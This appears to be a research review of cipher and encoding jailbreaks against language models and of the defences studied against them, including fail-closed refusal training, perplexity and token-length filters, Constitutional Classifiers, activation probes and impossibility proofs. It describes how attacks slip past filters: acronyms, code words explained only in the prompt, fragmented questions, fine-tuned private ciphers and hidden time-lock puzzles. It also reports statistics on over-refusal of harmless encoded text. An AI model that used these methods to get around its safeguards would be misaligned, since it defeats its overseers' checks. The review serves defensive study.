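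In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) aim for refusals that don't depend on any single direction. A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. They found that current models tend to do the opposite. In the four models they examined, removing one direction disabled refusal, and jailbreaks reduced activity along that direction by up to 83%.

The training runs in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. They remove it along with the directions from all earlier rounds, then train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, so it has to learn to refuse without using those directions. They also train it to keep its answers to 4,700 harmless requests close to the original model's.

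The removal step changes the model's internal activity *h* to

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of the matrix *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far. Suppose there is only one such direction, (4, 3), and the activity is (2, 1). The part of the activity along that direction is (1.76, 1.32), and subtracting it leaves (0.24, −0.32), which scores zero along (4, 3). Any refusal the model now learns has to use the other dimension. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so removing ten directions leaves plenty of room.

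Coalson and Hong tested the method on five open models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the average success rate of six jailbreaks from 28.4% to 1.6%. Four other training methods, including DeepRefusal, reduced it to between 2.1% and 11.1%. The best of these, latent adversarial training, trains a model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its internal activity. Its result was not reliably worse than the new method's.

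In Llama 3 8B, the jailbreaks reduced activity along the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but none suppressed all five. Attacks that rewrote a prompt over many attempts cut activity along the first two directions by more than half and along the other three by 25% to 45%. The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten, the model still answered only 1% of harmful requests, so some of its refusal must work through activity that these directions don't capture. In a comparison model, each training round removed only the newest direction. With all ten removed, that model answered 97% of harmful requests.

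The jailbreak closest to an encoding reverses the order of the words in a request, so the model has to put them back in order. The table shows how often this jailbreak succeeded before and after fail-closed training, and how often the models refused harmless requests in XSTest that sound dangerous.

| Model | Reversed harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% → 0% | 28% → 54% |
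| Llama 3 8B | 23% → 0.5% | 2% → 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% → 0% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% → 21.5% | 0% → 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61% → 3% | 6% → 4% |

Gemma 2 9B still answered more than a fifth of the reversed requests, but DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training each cut that rate to zero. Having more refusal directions evidently isn't always the best protection against altered text.

Reversing the words also leaves each one intact, so these results are weak evidence about ciphers. Spreading refusal over several directions should help when a model detects the harm but the jailbreak suppresses its refusal. If the model hasn't decoded the request yet, it may have no harm signal to trigger any of those directions. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from plain requests. Internal states from harmful prompts were copied into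 harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. The copied states caused refusal most often when they came from the middle layers, just after the harmful word. With a cipher, the model may have no readable word at that point to trigger refusal.

There is therefore limited evidence that any of these methods works on encodings missing from training. The case for reasoning is strongest, because it can turn many different encodings into the same plain text. It worked against Rivasseau's encoding, but only in a small test, and outsiders can't tell which encodings the companies had included in training.

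### The cost to harmless requests

A model can learn to refuse encoded harmful requests by treating odd text as a sign of danger. It might then also refuse harmless word puzzles, computer code, messages full of typos or text in an unfamiliar script. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done this when it refused to explain how to detect a bomb after a request spelled "bomb" in separate letters.

Fail-closed training made over-refusal worse in four of the five models. On average, refusals of the XSTest requests rose from about 8% to 20%, and Llama 2 refused more than half. Coalson and Hong report that the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests overall, but this average includes everyday requests, which the models almost always answered. The four other methods did worse on XSTest, with average refusal rates between 39% and 54%. All the XSTest rates come from only 50 test requests. Coalson and Hong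 had also trained their models on 200 other XSTest requests, which probably helped their method.

XSTest is in plain English, so it can't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests because the text is unusual. Zhang and colleagues searched the papers behind XSTest and OR-Bench, another widely used test of over-refusal, and found no mention of encodings or ciphers in either. A developer could therefore train a model on encoded attacks, see good results on both tests and still release one that refuses most harmless encoded puzzles.

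The available refusal rates for disguised harmless requests are high, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests with look-alike letters. Most of the increase in Tülu 3's refusals over plain text came from telling the model that the text was encoded. It refused 46% of harmless requests when it was told that plain text was encoded, and 50% when the letters were actually replaced.

Suppose one in 1,000 messages with unusual characters is a harmful request. Out of 10,000 such messages, a model with Tülu 3's final refusal rates in the table above would refuse about nine of the ten harmful ones and about 4,800 of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could defend refusing all messages with look-alike letters, because few people have an honest reason to type them. That argument is much weaker for typos and code, which people send often.

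It seems possible for a model to refuse most harmful encoded requests without refusing many harmless ones. When requests were written in the bold letters used in mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 86% of the harmful ones and only 9% of the harmless ones, almost as good as its results in plain text. Tülu 3 also refused few harmless requests in bold letters (6%), but it refused only 44% of the harmful ones. In another alphabet, it refused too many harmless requests.

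Maskey and colleagues recommend training a model to decode a request first and then judge it. This training would probably need to pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers in each encoding. A model trained only on the harmful requests could learn to refuse anything written in that encoding. Training only on harmless requests may teach it to read the encoding but not to refuse in it, as happened when Li and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B a cipher.

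## Can a separate filter catch what the model misses?

Developers can also put a separate filter around the model to check prompts, answers or both. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that this is much cheaper than retraining and that a company can add a filter after someone finds a new jailbreak. But filters are usually smaller and faster than the models they protect, so a model may be able to decode a request that its filter can't.

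### Word lists and normalisation

The simplest filter searches a prompt for words on a forbidden list. If the list contains "tulip", the filter would catch that word but miss "tul1p", "t u l i p" and "ghyvc". Developers can improve it by normalising the text first, which means replacing look-alike characters with standard ones, closing the gaps between single letters and undoing common encodings such as Base64. A program can also try all 25 shift ciphers almost instantly and check whether any produces a word on the list.

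Normalisation works only for encodings the developer has anticipated. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet into a substitution cipher, far too many to try, and a sender can explain a new one in the prompt. Codebreakers can solve a long message from its letter frequencies, but a one-sentence request may be too short for that. The filter would need a language model to understand the rule in the prompt and apply it.

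Neither method catches a word encoded in initials. "Ten Uncles Like Iced Peaches" contains only standard characters in correctly spelled words, so there is nothing to normalise, and none of its words would be on the list. A filter could join the initials of every run of words and look up the results, but some matches would occur by chance. If all letters were equally common as initials, a list of 100 four-letter words would produce a false match about once every 4,600 words. The filter would also need separate rules for last letters, second letters and so on.

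### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. The model reads the N tokens of a prompt and gives each one a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose the tokens of a four-token prompt have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the four tokens of an enciphered prompt have probabilities 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 71. A filter with a threshold of 20 would pass the first prompt and block the second. These numbers are invented, and real prompts are longer and less predictable.

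Maskey and colleagues added a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is hard to predict, to their deciphering test with GPT-4o. The filter cut the share of harmless Caesar-cipher texts that the model deciphered exactly from 90% to 10%, and the share of harmful instructions from 76% to 6%. It blocked most of this text whether or not it was harmful. It had almost no effect on Morse code, probably because Morse uses so few symbols that the next one is easy to predict.

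A filter that needs less computation can count characters per token, because encoded text breaks into more and shorter tokens than ordinary text. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each. The same passage in a Caesar cipher takes 294 tokens, an average of 2.1 characters each. Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts in plain text and in five encodings, including Base64 and leetspeak. With a suitable threshold for each of four tokenizers, the method distinguished plain from encoded text with at least 99% accuracy. Perplexity, measured with three small models, did not separate the two clearly.

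The method can also check a few tokens at a time, which helps when only part of a prompt is encoded. It works much less well when ordinary prompts may be in Chinese or Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to recognise such text. Like the perplexity filter, the method detects encoding, not harm. Programmers often have legitimate reasons to paste in Base64, so a service for them could hardly block everything the method flags.

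Neither measure is much use against initials. "Ten Uncles Like Iced Peaches" has 28 characters (including spaces), and the threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter would flag the phrase only if it broke into at least ten tokens. The phrase is odd, so its perplexity might be somewhat high, but a natural sentence can also spell out a word with its initials. However, an acronym prompt usually contains an instruction to join the initials, which a filter that understands instructions might recognise.

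### Checking the prompt or the answer

A classifier based on a language model can understand instructions, but it may fail to decode text that the guarded model can decode. Maskey and colleagues compared running Llama Guard on prompts, running it on answers, and having GPT-4o check its own answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o's exact decipherments got past these checks, averaged over four ciphers.

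| Filter | Harmless text | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Perplexity | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard on the answer | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o on its own answer | 48% | 6% | 2% |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked the prompt, but it blocked most harmful text when it checked the answer. The prompt contained only enciphered text, which GPT-4o deciphered into plain English in its answer. Unlike the perplexity filter, both answer checks left harmless text alone. By Maskey and colleagues' standard, though, blocking the deciphered instructions was over-refusal.

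A filter that checks the model's answer helps however the question was disguised, as long as the answer is in plain text. An explanation of how to grow tulips mentions bulbs and planting depths whether the question arrived in ROT13, in initials or as a poem, so the filter can work without identifying the disguise. The question needs to stay disguised only until the model reads it, but the user has to be able to read the answer for it to be useful.

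A user can get around an answer filter by asking for an encoded answer, as in the Base64 tests of Wei and colleagues. The filter might recognise Base64 without seeing the prompt. But if the prompt tells the model to write "teapot" whenever it means "tulip", an answer about planting teapots in autumn makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

Prompt classifiers might do better if developers described jailbreak techniques to them. Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector with and without their taxonomy of techniques in its instructions, and argue for including it. Most filters sort content by type of harm, so they have little evidence to use in the early turns of a conversation that becomes harmful gradually. A taxonomy lets the detector label the technique instead. For encoded text, labeling the technique has the same drawback as a perplexity filter, because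 harmless puzzles use the same technique as harmful requests.

Prompt checks on commercial systems still miss encrypted text. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that encrypted instructions had passed Grok's checks through a web page and Gemini's through its chat interface. By the time of the report, they were passing Gemini's checks less often.

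### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained both from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.

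Training the classifier on many disguised versions of a text, all with the same label, addresses the coverage problem in the classifier instead of the model. Detection generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of transformation. Peng and colleagues had found that training a model to refuse requests in one language game hardly helped with others, so such training may need variety to carry over.

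Sharma and colleagues also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, or to get an answer that can't be understood without the prompt. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. This could help with replies like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave to the acronym prompt, where the hidden word appeared at the start.

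Anthropic tested an early version of its filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in an area. The ten test questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

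Some participants tried encodings, but the best reports mostly relied on rewording questions until they seemed harmless, or on getting answers so long that they scored well with the automatic grader. In this test, the filters stopped far more attacks than the model's own refusals did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

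That version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, even though they used techniques that the researchers had left out of the training data. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though more for questions about chemistry, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The wider collection of test jailbreaks included ciphers, but the success rate combines many techniques, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers handled ciphers alone.

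### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this design. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of a question through a longer, harmless text for the model to reassemble. They got past the answer classifier by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes with code words that only the prompt explained. Two attacks that combined fragments with disguised answers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

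Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that processes the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. The classifier can use the prompt to identify what "teapot" stands for. If it misses a fragmented question in the prompt, it may still detect it in the answer, because the model often starts by reassembling the fragments in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data.

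This classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for savings. They first added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on the guarded model's own internal activity. For each token, the probe computes

σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the activity across all layers, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens before this conversion, so that one odd token doesn't block an answer. The probe is very cheap because the model has already computed *h*. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

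The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined their scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. The two made different mistakes, so together they detected more than either did alone.

The table compares the four designs. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

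| Design | Serious weaknesses | Test prompts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost is given relative to that of the first design, not that of running the guarded model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions.

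The improvement in robustness may partly be luck. At the first design's rate, we would expect about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 prompts and slightly fewer in 198,000, compared with the two and one actually found. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Zhu and colleagues later found that complex ciphers often evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers, though they also reduced answer quality.

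Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, when they rebuilt the older design to compare it with the new one, its rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have causes other than the new design, such as different training data or thresholds. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

All of these tests concern weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic's classifiers might not flag an encoded request for a fraudulent email, and extending them to many more topics might raise the refusal rate.

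### Ciphers taught through fine-tuning

A filter that reads both the prompt and the answer may still lack the rule for decoding them. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a copy of it on their own examples. A customer could teach the copy a cipher this way and later send harmful requests in that cipher without explaining the rule. Each training example can look harmless on its own.

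*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested monitors against seven cipher attacks on Llama 3.1 70B. Five replaced letters with other letters or numbers. The other two hid each word of the message at the start or end of a line of poetry, so the encoded text consisted entirely of ordinary words. The table shows how often each monitor detected harmful requests.

| Monitor | Letter and number ciphers | First word of each line | Last word of each line |
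|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A Claude model told to look for ciphers | 100% | 46% | 81% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | Over 99% | 87% | 89% |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model | 97–100% | 100% | 99% |

Of the evidence here, the poems are the most similar to an acronym prompt. The Claude model had examples of what to look for and caught every request in the letter and number ciphers, which are visibly strange, but it missed more than half of the poems with the message in the first words. The probe did best even on the last-word poems, which it was not trained on, although it was trained on the first-word version.

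These rates probably overstate how well the monitors recognise harm. Every enciphered request in the test was harmful, so a monitor that flagged all enciphered text would have scored 100%. The prompts for the Claude model and the self-checking model even included an instruction to reject encrypted messages. The test would need harmless requests in the same ciphers to distinguish recognising harm from detecting a cipher, as in the harm gap that Zhang and colleagues measured. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt their method to the probe.

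### If any text can be a disguise

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that a filter that reads only the answer and judges its meaning can never be reliable. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rule the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user can reverse. They also require the filter to forbid any disguised version of a forbidden text that the user can turn back into the original.

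They prove that such a filter must forbid either everything or nothing. Suppose it permits "Tulips bloom in May" and forbids some other text, F. A reversible rule can swap these two texts and leave all others unchanged. The user might know that rule and use "Tulips bloom in May" to stand for F, so the filter must forbid that sentence too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

The proof is valid, but the swapping rule has to contain F, so a user who can write the rule already has the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a rule they could write without knowing the answer in advance, such as encryption. Encrypted answers usually look like nonsense, so a filter could block them by refusing anything unreadable, but this would also block harmless encoded text. Rules that produce readable text, like the poems, are harder to block.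 Glukhov and colleagues also note that models make mistakes when applying rules, although access to tools that run code removes much of this difficulty.

Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt. If the prompt states the rule, the filter can take it into account. But the rule may be a computer program, and Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can determine what every program does. The theorem holds strictly only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. In practice, a filter could run a short program and inspect the result, or block the request if the program takes too long.

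Glukhov and colleagues also object that a user can, without encoding anything, split a forbidden task into harmless questions and ask each one in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one exchange at a time can't detect this, even if it reads both the request and the reply. The user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, which limits how much this method helps a beginner.

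### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) start from the gap in computing power between a prompt filter and the model it protects. Their filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internal workings and must let ordinary prompts through. They also assume that harmless prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, and using more computers in parallel doesn't speed up the solution.

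The best-known kind asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. As a small example, take r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10. The solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When *n* is hundreds of digits long, there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to find its two factors, so the solver can't use the shortcut.

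In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The sender uses these digits in place of random choices when generating an ordinary prompt word by word. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

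This formalizes Wei and colleagues' parity argument about weak filters, but it proves only that some model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior is contrived, since no ordinary assistant searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They regard it as a warning, because weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine presents the results as holding for any system that relies on filters, which the theorem doesn't establish. The magazine also describes a more practical experiment in which a simple substitution cipher got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

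If the filter has as much computing power as the model, it can solve the puzzle and the proof no longer applies. Ball and colleagues extend the result to stronger filters, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key that the filter lacks. A model that a customer has taught a private cipher is fairly close to this case. Ball and colleagues also question the point of a filter as powerful as the model. It would need about as much computing power to run, someone would have to make sure it was safe, and a developer could then use it in place of the model.

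A probe avoids much of this objection because it reuses computation the guarded model has already done. The theorem doesn't apply to it either, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internal activity. A probe's main limit is that it can detect only what the model represents. For some disguises, the harm signal is weak until the model starts to answer, as Chua and colleagues found with requests recast as code. The probe in Anthropic's system keeps running during the answer, so it could still respond to a late signal.

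Ball and colleagues separately prove that a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer can fail, even if it has more computing power than the model, when harm is very hard to recognise from the text. In their proof, an answer's harmfulness depends on a hidden puzzle that the filter can't solve in any reasonable time. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that answer filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are usually recognisable, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt a filter that checks for them.

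If the answer is encoded, a filter has to decode it before judging it. A filter as capable as the model, with the same prompt and any secret needed for decoding, should usually be able to decode the answer, but it can still misjudge the result. The fine-tuned Llama model had learned to read the poems, but it missed about one in eight of the harmful ones when it judged them itself.
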